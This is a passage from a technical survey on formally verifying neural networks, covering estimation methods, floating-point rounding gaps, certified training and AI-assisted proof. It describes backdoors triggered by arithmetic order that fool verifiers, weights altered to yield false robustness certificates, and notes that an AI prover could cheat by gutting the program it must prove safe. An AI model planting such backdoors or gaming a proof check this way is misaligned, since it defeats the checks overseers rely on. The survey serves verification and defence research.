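In a wide random network, c is typically around 1/√n for two different units. At width 256 that is 1/16, so the first term is about 0.016 and the second about 0.0003. The algorithm can therefore safely cut the series short, except for a unit's covariance with itself, where c = 1 and the later terms don't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues handle such repeated units separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

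The algorithm applies the presumption of independence by mostly treating cumulants above order K as zero. Raising K makes the estimate more accurate but the calculation longer. With n = 256 units, there are about 65,000 entries at second order, 17 million at third and 4.3 billion at fourth, many of them duplicates. Storing the high-order entries more compactly saves a factor of n.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with that saving, the amount of computation grows as n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, an error ε of at most about 1/n, and a polynomial activation function. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

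The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its algorithms with sampling on five random ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4, though the theory predicts that greater width would restore the advantage. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

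The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the output to 1 if a final value exceeded 3 and to 0 otherwise, so the average output was the small probability of exceeding 3. The algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples, which would usually contain no such event. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

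### Why trained networks are harder

Training can create the kind of relation that the algorithm ignores. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent random signs, and let x₃ be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so their averages and covariances are the same as for three independent signs. A method that stops at second order would estimate the average of x₁x₂x₃ as 0, but the product is always 1. A strong three-way relation like this is very unlikely in a wide random network, but a trained network may use one to do its task.

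Tracking every high-order cumulant would take far too much computation, so an estimator needs information about which ones matter. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that for every type of network there is an estimator which, given a suitable explanation roughly no longer than the weights, matches the accuracy of sampling in the same time. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person. The plan is to build it up during training, as each change to the weights adds structure.

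So far this is mostly a plan. The most advanced case in that 2025 account was a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer were trained, and even that solution was incomplete. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees stop applying once the weights are no longer random. The Alignment Research Center researcher who discusses AlphaZero concedes that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

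*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a theorist who left ARC after just over a year, is more sceptical. An explanation of limited size can't include everything, so the method that builds it must choose what is worth including. The theorist considers this choice crucial for explaining anything interesting and says nobody knows how to make it.

### What an estimate can do in place of an error bound

For an exactly specified task, researchers could estimate the network's error directly. They can often treat the specified function and the measure of error as extra layers of the network if both have simple formulas. An estimator that worked on trained networks could then give the average error over a stated distribution of inputs, or the probability that the error exceeds 0.001. It could give these estimates even for failures too rare to show up in tests, and developers could train the network to make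 those failures rarer.

The estimate would come with no guarantee for the particular network, because the accuracy theorem of Wu and colleagues concerns an average over random weights. If the root-mean-square error over those networks is δ, then at most 1% of them can have an estimate that is off by more than 10δ, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones. A trained network isn't a random draw from that collection, so even the 1% bound doesn't apply to it. Random testing has a firmer basis because its guarantee holds for any fixed network, however its weights were chosen, as long as the test inputs are fresh.

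Advice raises a similar difficulty. *Competing with sampling* doesn't require the estimator to check that its explanation is correct, because the accuracy is supposed to come from the procedure that produced the explanation during training. Someone who receives only a network and an explanation would have to trust that procedure. With a proof, the recipient can run the checker instead of trusting an account of the training.

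An estimate also cannot rule out a bad input. Suppose an estimate gives a one-in-a-billion chance that a trained sine network is wrong by more than 0.001 on a random double-precision input between −π/4 and π/4. Even if that estimate were exactly right, the network would be wrong by more than 0.001 on about nine billion inputs.

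## Whether the proof is about the network that actually runs

Most of the proofs described so far are about functions on real numbers, which no computer evaluates exactly. People use the word "network" for three different objects:

- the function over real numbers that the weights define
- the exported file that a verifier reads, which lists the network's operations and weights, usually in an exchange format called ONNX
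- the program that runs on a chip and rounds after nearly every operation

The exported file can already differ from the trained network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that some export tools record only the operations of one run, so they can miss branches that the run didn't take. A mistake in how to pad an image, or in which words an attention layer may use, gives a file that still runs but computes something else. A robustness proof for that file can be valid without applying to the intended network.

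The file also doesn't specify how the final program will round. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX files leave out the implementation details that a proof about rounding needs.

### One set of weights, several functions

Single-precision numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. The order of a three-term sum therefore matters:

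(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

A unit that adds 10⁸x, x and −10⁸x computes x over the real numbers. In single precision, two programs with the same weights can compute different functions, because one order of addition returns x for every input between 0 and 1, and another returns 0 for all of them.

In ordinary trained networks the differences are usually far smaller, but they can still break simple properties. In exact arithmetic, the softsign function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x increases. Manino and colleagues show that its single-precision version sometimes decreases. For example, it returns 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for a number slightly above 15.

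On graphics processors, the order in which numbers are added often depends on things other than the input. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that a server processes several users' requests together, and that the batch size affects which summing method it uses. The same question can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other requests are processed with it. They cite measurements on a language model with seven billion weights, run in a 16-bit format, in which changing the batch size and the processors shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

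A verifier also cannot look up the rules for accumulation and rounding. NVIDIA's documentation for its matrix-multiplication units, the tensor cores, describes the order of accumulation and the rounding as "unspecified", according to *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025). Researchers have to infer the rules by running test inputs on the chips. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) did this for eleven processors and found that an earlier published model of one of them gave different results from the chip on some inputs.

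### Certificates that turned out to be false

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to show that rounding can make a verifier's robustness claims false. They ran a complete verifier on two small image classifiers, with 32 images for each. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched the permitted region for an image that the running program classified differently. They repeated the search for five standard implementations of each network and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes, in 64 attempts.

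The 82 cases don't give a failure rate for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would accept. Looser methods have some protection against such images. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the adjusted ones. But when Jia and Rinard also chose the weights, they could make CROWN issue false certificates too.

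*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) planted backdoors in networks that were triggered by the execution environment instead of by a particular input. The trigger was the order or precision of the arithmetic. A verifier can correctly bound the real-number function of such a network, and round its own calculations safely, but still be wrong about the deployed program. George and colleagues cite this work for the distinction between theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number function, and practical soundness, which concerns the program.

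Murray tested normally trained and deliberately altered networks, using a certifier that was itself formally verified and computed in exact arithmetic. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter. At the usual distances, a search starting from the certified test images found none. Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, which lowered the digit classifier's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. After this, at least 24 of its 9,549 certified test images had false certificates, and the other two classifiers had at least 204 and 370. Rounding is therefore a small gap in the proof for a normally trained network of this size, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier.

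### Adding rounding to the bound

The most direct remedy is to include rounding errors in the proof. Murray does this for a simple kind of robustness certificate. Let m be the difference between the score of the network's chosen label and that of another label, and suppose this difference changes by at most L per unit of distance the input moves. In exact arithmetic, if m > L·r, moving the input by a distance of up to r can't give the other label a higher score.

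Rounding can change the computed lead by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so no larger value of L would account for it. Instead, let e bound the effect of rounding on the lead at every input within r. The computed lead may be too high by e at the original input and too low by e at the changed one. The label is therefore safe if

computed lead > L·r + 2e.

Finding e is a problem that numerical analysts solved decades ago. *DTX* (2026) gives the classical bounds for the error in a sum of K numbers, where u is the largest relative error of one operation:

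- adding one number at a time: (K − 1)·u·(|x₁| + … + |x_K|)
- adding in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on: ⌈log₂ K⌉·u·(|x₁| + … + |x_K|)

Each number passes through at most K − 1 additions, whatever the order, so the first bound holds for every order (up to terms of order u²). It can therefore be used without knowing the order in which a chip adds, provided that each addition rounds in the standard way. For the sum of 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸, the bound on the error is about 24, which covers both answers and shows that neither is reliable.

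The table shows how much this reduces what the method could certify in Murray's tests. Each figure is the percentage of test inputs certified. In the last column, the method uses measurements from a double-precision run of the network to tighten the bounds.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Single precision | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
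| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

Results on the photographs are poor because the pixel values are large compared with the changes the certificate allows. Another network with the same hidden layers, trained on handwritten characters, lost only about one percentage point.

Precision matters even more. In double precision, accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of inputs certified on any network, but in half precision, a 16-bit format with u = 2⁻¹¹, the method certified none. A photograph has 3,072 input values, and 3,072 × 2⁻¹¹ is 1.5, so the bound on the first layer's rounding error can exceed the sum of the absolute values of the terms the layer adds.

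Murray proved the theory in Rocq (formerly Coq), but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python. Most other verifiers ignore rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, among those that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. Some researchers check afterwards whether rounding could have changed the result. The large experiments in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the paper reports that no certified margin was close enough to zero for rounding to reverse the result.

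### Fixing the arithmetic

Engineers can also make the program compute one definite function by fixing the order of every sum. Yang and colleagues report that this reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20% in one earlier project, but the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 made its training fully repeatable and reported little or no slowdown in most cases. Yang and colleagues also built a checker that can prove that two compiled programs for graphics processors always return identical bits, in which case a proof about one also holds for the other.

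If every sum is exact, the order of addition doesn't matter. *CertiSum* (2026) achieves this for a 4-bit format by checking in advance that the sums will fit without rounding. In networks that use only integers, the order also doesn't matter unless a sum overflows. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) translates the exact bit-level behaviour of such networks into constraints for a solver.

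In theory, fixed-precision arithmetic does not make verification harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks in fixed-precision arithmetic, as it is over exact fractions. An earlier paper seemed to show that it was harder, but they attribute the difference to that paper's richer specification language.

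Verifying the code that actually runs a network is very difficult with current tools. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small verification problems as C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 weights, and ran eight leading software verifiers on them. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

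### Checking the verifier's work

A verifier is also a program, with its own bugs and rounding errors. Proving a mature verifier correct would be "close to infeasible", according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), but researchers have proved parts of verifiers correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) verifies the component of one tool that divides up the input region, but not the routines that test each piece.

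Alternatively, the verifier can write down its proof so that a much smaller program can check it. A counterexample is enough to disprove a property, but a proof that the property holds is a tree of cases like those in branch and bound. In each final case, the checker only has to confirm that some linear inequalities contradict each other. For example, if x ≤ 0.5 and y = x/2, then multiplying the inequality by 1/2 gives y ≤ 0.25, which contradicts y ≥ 0.3. The verifier may need a long search to find the right multipliers, but the checker just multiplies the inequalities by them and adds the results.

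The tree can still be enormous, and Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that verifiers also have to switch off some of their optimisations to produce it. They propose proving the property for a smaller network that encloses the original's behaviour, and separately proving that the enclosure holds. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average, but increased running time by 7% to 20%.

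The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the one built into Marabou, a widely used verifier, is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have since built a formally verified checker. Even a perfect checker confirms only the theorem it is given, which for Marabou is about real arithmetic.

Rounding causes a similar problem when the weights are secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince a customer that its network has some property without revealing the weights. Such proofs use a finite field, in which numbers wrap around at a large prime, so fractions must be rounded to a fixed number of digits. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, September 2026) showed that earlier systems had overlooked rounding errors that could make their certificates unsound. Its system uses interval bounds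 that remain valid in a finite field, and is up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier system for certifying fairness.

### One definition for running and proving

TorchLean aims to ensure that the network someone runs is the same one they prove things about. A user defines a network once, in Lean. TorchLean turns it into a graph of operations, each with an exact mathematical meaning, and uses that graph to run the network, train it and bound its output. The graph's values can be real numbers, intervals or a bit-by-bit model of single-precision numbers. Outside tools can suggest bounds, but a Lean program has to check them against the graph.

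The guarantees differ from part to part:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Training computes the right derivatives over real numbers, if the rule for each operation is right | Proved |
| The graph computes the same function as the user's program | Proved for a limited class of programs |
| Interval and linear bounds enclose the true output | Proved for some operations |
| The single-precision model matches correctly rounded real arithmetic | Proved for core operations with finite results |
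| Bounds from outside verifiers | Checked in Lean |
| Code for graphics processors, including NVIDIA's libraries | Tested or trusted |
| Real chips behave like the single-precision model | Trusted |

The last two rows cover the hardware on which nearly all large networks run. George and colleagues acknowledge this boundary and leave each user to justify it. Some of their own checks also cross it. For example, TorchLean's best built-in method proved 6 of 30 handwritten-digit problems, but it used the computer's ordinary floating-point numbers, which can't be reasoned about in Lean's logic.

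Exact computation is also slow. One step in designing a neural controller took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, the standard software for training networks, and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact single-precision model, around 80,000 times as long.

### Is this part of the gap fundamental?

Classical numerical software has the same problem. A Fourier transform also gives slightly different results on different machines, and the usual response is to use an error bound that covers all of them. Where the exact bits matter, programmers can use CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of a program, including its floating-point arithmetic. These proofs also assume that the chip works correctly, but they rely on a published standard for how it rounds. Tensor cores have no such public specification, although manufacturers could in principle publish one.

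The gap between the three objects is therefore mostly an engineering problem. Rounding-error analysis already covers additions done in an unknown order, fixed arithmetic leaves verification in the same complexity class, and double precision makes the effect of rounding negligible for small networks. The remaining work on export tools, compilers and chips is laborious, but it doesn't require understanding what the weights do.

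Large networks in low precision are harder because a worst-case bound on their rounding errors can grow from layer to layer, as it does for other structureless errors. If each layer can at most double an error, a half-precision error of 2⁻¹¹ could grow to ½ after ten more layers. Many chips reduce the problem by multiplying in half precision and adding in single precision, and Murray suggests extending the proofs to cover this. A proof could also treat the rounded program as the exact object, which would leave no rounding error to bound, but it would have to track individual bits. The software verifiers that do this don't yet work reliably on more than one layer.

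## Building or training networks so that proofs become easier

A ReLU network can have an error bound as simple as the polynomial's if we choose its weights for that purpose. We can divide the interval from −π/4 to π/4 into 77 equal pieces and, on each piece, join the two end points of the sine curve with a straight line. On a piece of width w, the line differs from the curve by at most w²/8 times the largest absolute value of the second derivative, which is about 0.71 over the whole interval. In exact arithmetic, the error is therefore at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, about the same as for the three-term polynomial. The network needs 77 ReLU units, one for the initial slope and one for each of the 76 bends.

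The lack of proofs may come from the current practice of training networks without regard to proof. The alternatives are to construct the weights directly, train for provability, restrict the architecture, or replace the trained network with something simpler.

### Constructing the weights

The universal approximation theorem extends this kind of construction to every continuous function. Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, proved a version for functions of one variable in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Coq. Their network uses sigmoid units, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rise smoothly from 0 to 1. For a function f on an interval from a to b, with evenly spaced points xₖ, it computes

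G(x) = f(a)·σ(w(x − x₀)) + Σₖ (f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁))·σ(w(x − xₖ)).

When w is large, each unit is nearly a step function, so the network's output is close to a staircase that rises or falls by the right amount at each step. The error has two sources. Units whose steps are far from x do not output exactly 0 or 1, and a larger w reduces this error. The function f also changes between steps, and using more steps reduces the resulting error.

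The proof includes a method for choosing the number of units and w. For one wavy function on [0, 1] and an error of 0.01, Bryant and colleagues calculate that about 6,900 units are enough, with w around 61,000. For the sine and an error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, their method gives about 400,000 units, roughly 5,000 times as many as the straight-line construction uses.

The theorem doesn't involve learning, although they remark that it shows that f "can be learned" by such a network. The formula calculates the weights from the values of f. If someone trains a network of the same size on examples of the sine, the theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but not that training will find them. Using the formula instead needs no training, but one must already be able to compute f accurately at 400,000 points.

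A network can approximate a function well and still be hard to verify. Mirman and colleagues cite two theorems from 2020 on this problem. Baader and colleagues proved that networks that interval propagation can analyse are universal approximators, and Wang and colleagues showed that two hidden layers are enough for this.

Increasing functions show how this is possible. If f increases and f(a) is not negative, then no output weight in the formula for G is negative, and every unit increases with x. For inputs between l and u, interval arithmetic then gives the exact output range, from G(l) to G(u). If f both rises and falls, some weights are negative, and the computed range can be too wide because interval arithmetic does not account for all the units depending on the same x. The general theorems need a more elaborate construction to keep this excess small, and they prove only that suitable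 networks exist. Wang and colleagues showed that converting an arbitrary network into a form that interval arithmetic can analyse is NP-hard.

Programmers can also construct transformers with Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023. It turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. Steps that move information between positions become attention layers, and steps that work on a single position become MLP layers. To copy a value from a chosen position, for example, an attention layer can give that position a much higher score than the others. If its score is 100 higher and the text has 1,000 positions, all the other positions together get less than 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ of the attention, which gives a bound on the copying error.

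Compiled transformers are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers know the correct explanation in advance. But a compiled transformer can only do what somebody has written a program for, which excludes most of the tasks people train transformers to do.

### Training for provability

Certified training keeps the usual training process but changes the loss. For each example, a verifier calculates an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to the input could cause, and training lowers that bound.

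Suppose a picture shows a cat, and a network with two labels scores "cat" 3 points above "dog". The usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.05, so ordinary training on this picture would change the weights very little. But if interval bounds guarantee only that the lead stays above −2 when the pixels change slightly, the certified loss is ln(1 + e²), or about 2.1, and training continues to adjust the weights. It can lower this loss by making the network less sensitive to the pixels, or by finding weights that give tighter intervals.

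Intervals usually work better for training than linear relaxations, even though their bounds are looser. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite a possible reason, that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and therefore harder to minimise. But training on the interval loss alone greatly lowers accuracy. The best recent methods combine the interval loss, which overestimates the worst case, with the loss on adversarial examples, which underestimates it. Adversarial examples are altered inputs that a search program has found to be especially harmful.

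Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network only on adversarial examples. They then train a "student" with the same seven-layer architecture to minimise a mixture of the interval loss and a second loss, which measures how far the student's answer on an altered picture is from the teacher's answer on the original. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The proofs cover every change of up to 2 or 8 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

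| Allowed change | Network | Correct on original images (%) | Correct under attack (%) | Proved correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | About 0 |
| 2 | Student | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| 8 | Teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | About 0 |
| 8 | Student | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

The teacher withstood a strong set of attacks on 72% of the images at the smaller radius, so it is probably robust on many of them. But α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. It proved the student robust on nearly all the images where the student withstood attack. Because the two networks differ only in their weights, this is strong evidence that training can determine whether a network is practical to verify.

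The student, though, loses 9 percentage points of accuracy on the original images at the smaller radius and 20 at the larger one. Even the teacher is well below the 95% or more that networks reach without training for robustness. Progress has also been slow. In 2021 Mirman and colleagues gave the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as roughly 60%.

Published figures are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that researchers commonly choose their training settings using the same images they report results on. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results were always worse. They also tuned older and newer methods equally carefully and found that the newer ones had improved less than their publications suggested. At the larger radius, plain interval training from 2018 was still among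 the best methods for users who care most about ordinary accuracy.

Verification still takes a long time, even for networks trained to make it easier. In one experiment, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the candidate networks from a single training method. A shorter time limit for each image reduced this to 208 hours without changing which candidates ranked best.

These certificates concern labels near known images, but certified training doesn't depend on labels. If g has a formula, training could lower a proved bound on |f(x) − g(x)|. Ladner and Althoff did something close to this when they retrained a substitute for part of a language model. To get a bound over the whole domain, training would have to cover all of it instead of small regions around examples. This is practical when the network has one input but not when it has hundreds.

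### Restricting the architecture

Some architectures guarantee a property whatever the weights are, so it still holds after training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such family, the 1-Lipschitz networks. If the input moves by some distance, the output moves by at most that distance.

A network never increases the distance between two inputs if none of its layers does. ReLU units meet this condition, and so does any matrix whose largest singular value is at most 1. Designers often use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. One method trains a square matrix θ and uses the matrix exp(θ − θᵀ) in the network, where θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. This matrix is orthogonal for every θ, so training can change θ freely.

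The simple kind of robustness certificate that Murray studied then requires only one run of the network. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by m, no change to the input of length less than m/√2 can change the label. An ordinary network's steepness also has a limit, but multiplying the limits for its layers usually gives a bound far too large to be useful.

This property also makes it possible to prove an error bound from tests. Suppose a network with one input is meant to compute the sine, and both functions are 1-Lipschitz. If the network is tested at points 0.001 apart from −π/4 to π/4, about 1,570 in all, every other point in that interval is within 0.0005 of a tested one. Over that distance, the difference between the two functions can grow by at most 0.001, so the worst-case error is at most the largest error in the tests plus 0.001. As with any grid, though, the number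 of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The main drawback of the restriction is that the network can't respond sharply to small differences, even where the correct answer depends on them. Whether this hurts performance depends on the radius. Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, has a certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, compared with 35.8% for their own method. At the smaller radius, SortNet reaches 56.9% and their method reaches 65.1%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at the larger radius.

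#### Input-convex networks

An input-convex network has no negative weights after its first layer. Its output is therefore a convex function of its input, so the graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. One example is the two-unit network ½·max(0, x) + max(0, x − ½), which approximates x².

The lowest output of such a network on a region with linear boundaries is easy to find. The exact encoding of a ReLU uses a switch, but here the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z are enough. Lowering y to max(0, z) never raises the output, because no later weight is negative, so removing the switches leaves the minimum unchanged. The problem is then an ordinary linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The highest output over a box takes longer to find. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, so with d inputs it is enough to run the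 network at the 2ᵈ corners, however many units it has.

Froese and colleagues prove similar results about steepness. For a network with d inputs, they find the largest possible change in the output by solving 2d linear programs when the sizes of the input changes add up to at most 1, but they need 2ᵈ programs when each input may change by up to 1. For general ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even approximating these quantities within a constant factor is NP-hard.

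Input-convex networks can't approximate functions that are far from convex. For example, sin x is 0, 0.383 and 0.707 at x = 0, π/8 and π/4. A convex function's value at π/8 is at most the average of its values at 0 and π/4, and for the sine that average is 0.354. An input-convex network of any size must therefore differ from the sine by at least 0.014 at one of these three points.

Subtracting one input-convex network from another removes this limitation but makes verification hard again. Any ReLU network with one hidden layer is such a difference, since its units can be grouped by the sign of their output weights, and verification is already hard for these networks.

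### Replacing the network with something simpler

If a trained network has learned a simple algorithm, it may be possible to extract the algorithm as a program and prove things about the program instead. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues tried extracting programs from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. They trained networks on 62 algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their software simplified each network, matched its internal states to whole numbers, and searched for short formulas that describe how one state leads to the next. It produced working Python programs for 32 of the tasks.

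A programmer can verify a program extracted from a network by classical methods and run it in place of the network. The proof doesn't cover the network, which is no longer needed. However, anything the network has learned that the program doesn't capture is lost. This hardly matters for algorithmic tasks, because a short program can do the whole job, but there may be no short program to extract from a network that recognises cats.

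*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* leaves the network unchanged and looks for a small circuit inside it that behaves the same way. The method gives the same input to the full network and to a copy in which everything outside the circuit outputs zero. A verifier tries to prove that their outputs differ by at most δ for every input in a region around some chosen images. The search starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, restoring the part if the verifier can no longer prove this bound.

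The table compares this search with the usual one, which checks agreement only on sample inputs. Sizes are averages, counted in units for handwritten digits and in image filters for the other tasks. The researchers looked for 100 circuits of each kind per task.

| Task | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Sampled circuits that agree on the whole region (%) | Time, sampled (s) | Time, proved (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
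| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 0.31 | 612 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 0.01 | 180 |

The new search accepts only circuits that are proved to agree with the network on the whole region. Most circuits from the usual search disagree with the network somewhere in that region, although circuits only slightly larger would have agreed throughout. The proofs made the search thousands of times slower.

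Removing one part at a time can miss much smaller circuits. Suppose three parts output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂ and the first part alone is enough. But removing any single part changes the output, so the search stops with all three. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a stricter test avoids this problem. It requires the circuit to agree with the network when the parts outside the circuit take any values they could produce on inputs from the region, not just when they are set to zero.

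A proof about a circuit could contribute to an error bound for the network if the circuit's error also had a proved bound, since the two bounds could be added. But to prove the value of δ, the verifier must analyse the full network and the circuit together, which is more work than bounding the network's output alone. The smaller circuit saves effort only if people want to prove several further properties. The experiments all used small image networks.

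### Language models

Nobody has yet used any of these methods to prove that a large language model computes a specified function. The number of weights is not the only obstacle, and for some properties it is not the main one. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with one to two billion weights, whereas most earlier ones had 32 million or fewer. On the ImageNet photo collection, their certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks, and it was still improving as the networks grew.

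In these classifiers, Hu and colleagues combine information from different parts of an image by shifting some of the numbers at each position to the neighbouring position, instead of using attention. The shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances exactly.

Attention can magnify a small change without limit. Suppose three positions hold the numbers 0, 100 and −100, and the score between two positions is the product of their numbers. The first position's scores are all 0, so it attends equally to all three positions and outputs their average, 0. If its number changes from 0 to 0.01, its scores for the other two positions become 1 and −1, and its output jumps to about 57. Larger numbers in the other positions would make the jump larger.

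Researchers have tried to reduce this effect by basing the scores on squared distances or on the angle between vectors. With squared distances, the limit on steepness gets worse as the text gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks, the standard design for images. They consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

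It may be more practical to put a provable component inside an ordinary language model, as Mohsenvand did with an attention layer for the ancestor relation. The layer has a restricted design and is trained, and a check of its trained weights shows whether the training succeeded.

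## Whether more capable automated provers will close the gap

Proofs based on interpretability have taken a great deal of expert labour, and AI systems can now supply much of that labour. One might therefore expect proofs about trained networks to become common soon. The argument runs as follows:

1. Proofs about programs are rare mainly because they are hard to find.
2. AI is making the search for proofs cheap.
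3. Checking a proof is easy, so nobody needs to trust the AI that found it.
4. Proofs about neural networks will therefore follow.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, defend the first three steps. They call formal verification a "search problem" because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, while a valid proof is easy to recognise. They mention a checker with only 300 lines of code that can check proofs in nearly all of mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. They point out that AI had already mastered other exponentially large searches, such as those in Go and chess.

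However, Tegmark and Omohundro don't draw the conclusion in step 4. They think the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify easily. Under their proposal, networks would discover algorithms, and AI would turn them into conventional programs with proofs attached. Secure hardware would run a powerful program only if it had a proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that has to show that the AI system meets the specification. The framework includes verification both before a system runs and while it is running. Checks during use can examine each action the system proposes without any proof about the network itself.

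### What AI provers achieved in 2026

There is now strong evidence that AI is making proof search easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a formal verification company. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who led the compact-proof study of networks that find the largest of four numbers, co-wrote it.

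The method starts from tests that the libraries' developers had already written. A fuzz harness is a short program that feeds random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the system turns such a test into a theorem:

1. It compiles the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, with extra checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
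2. It combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and automatically generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a genuine bug, it repairs the library and proves the statement for the repaired version.

An AI system could cheat at the last step by rewriting the program to do almost nothing, so the developers penalised repairs and recorded them for auditing.

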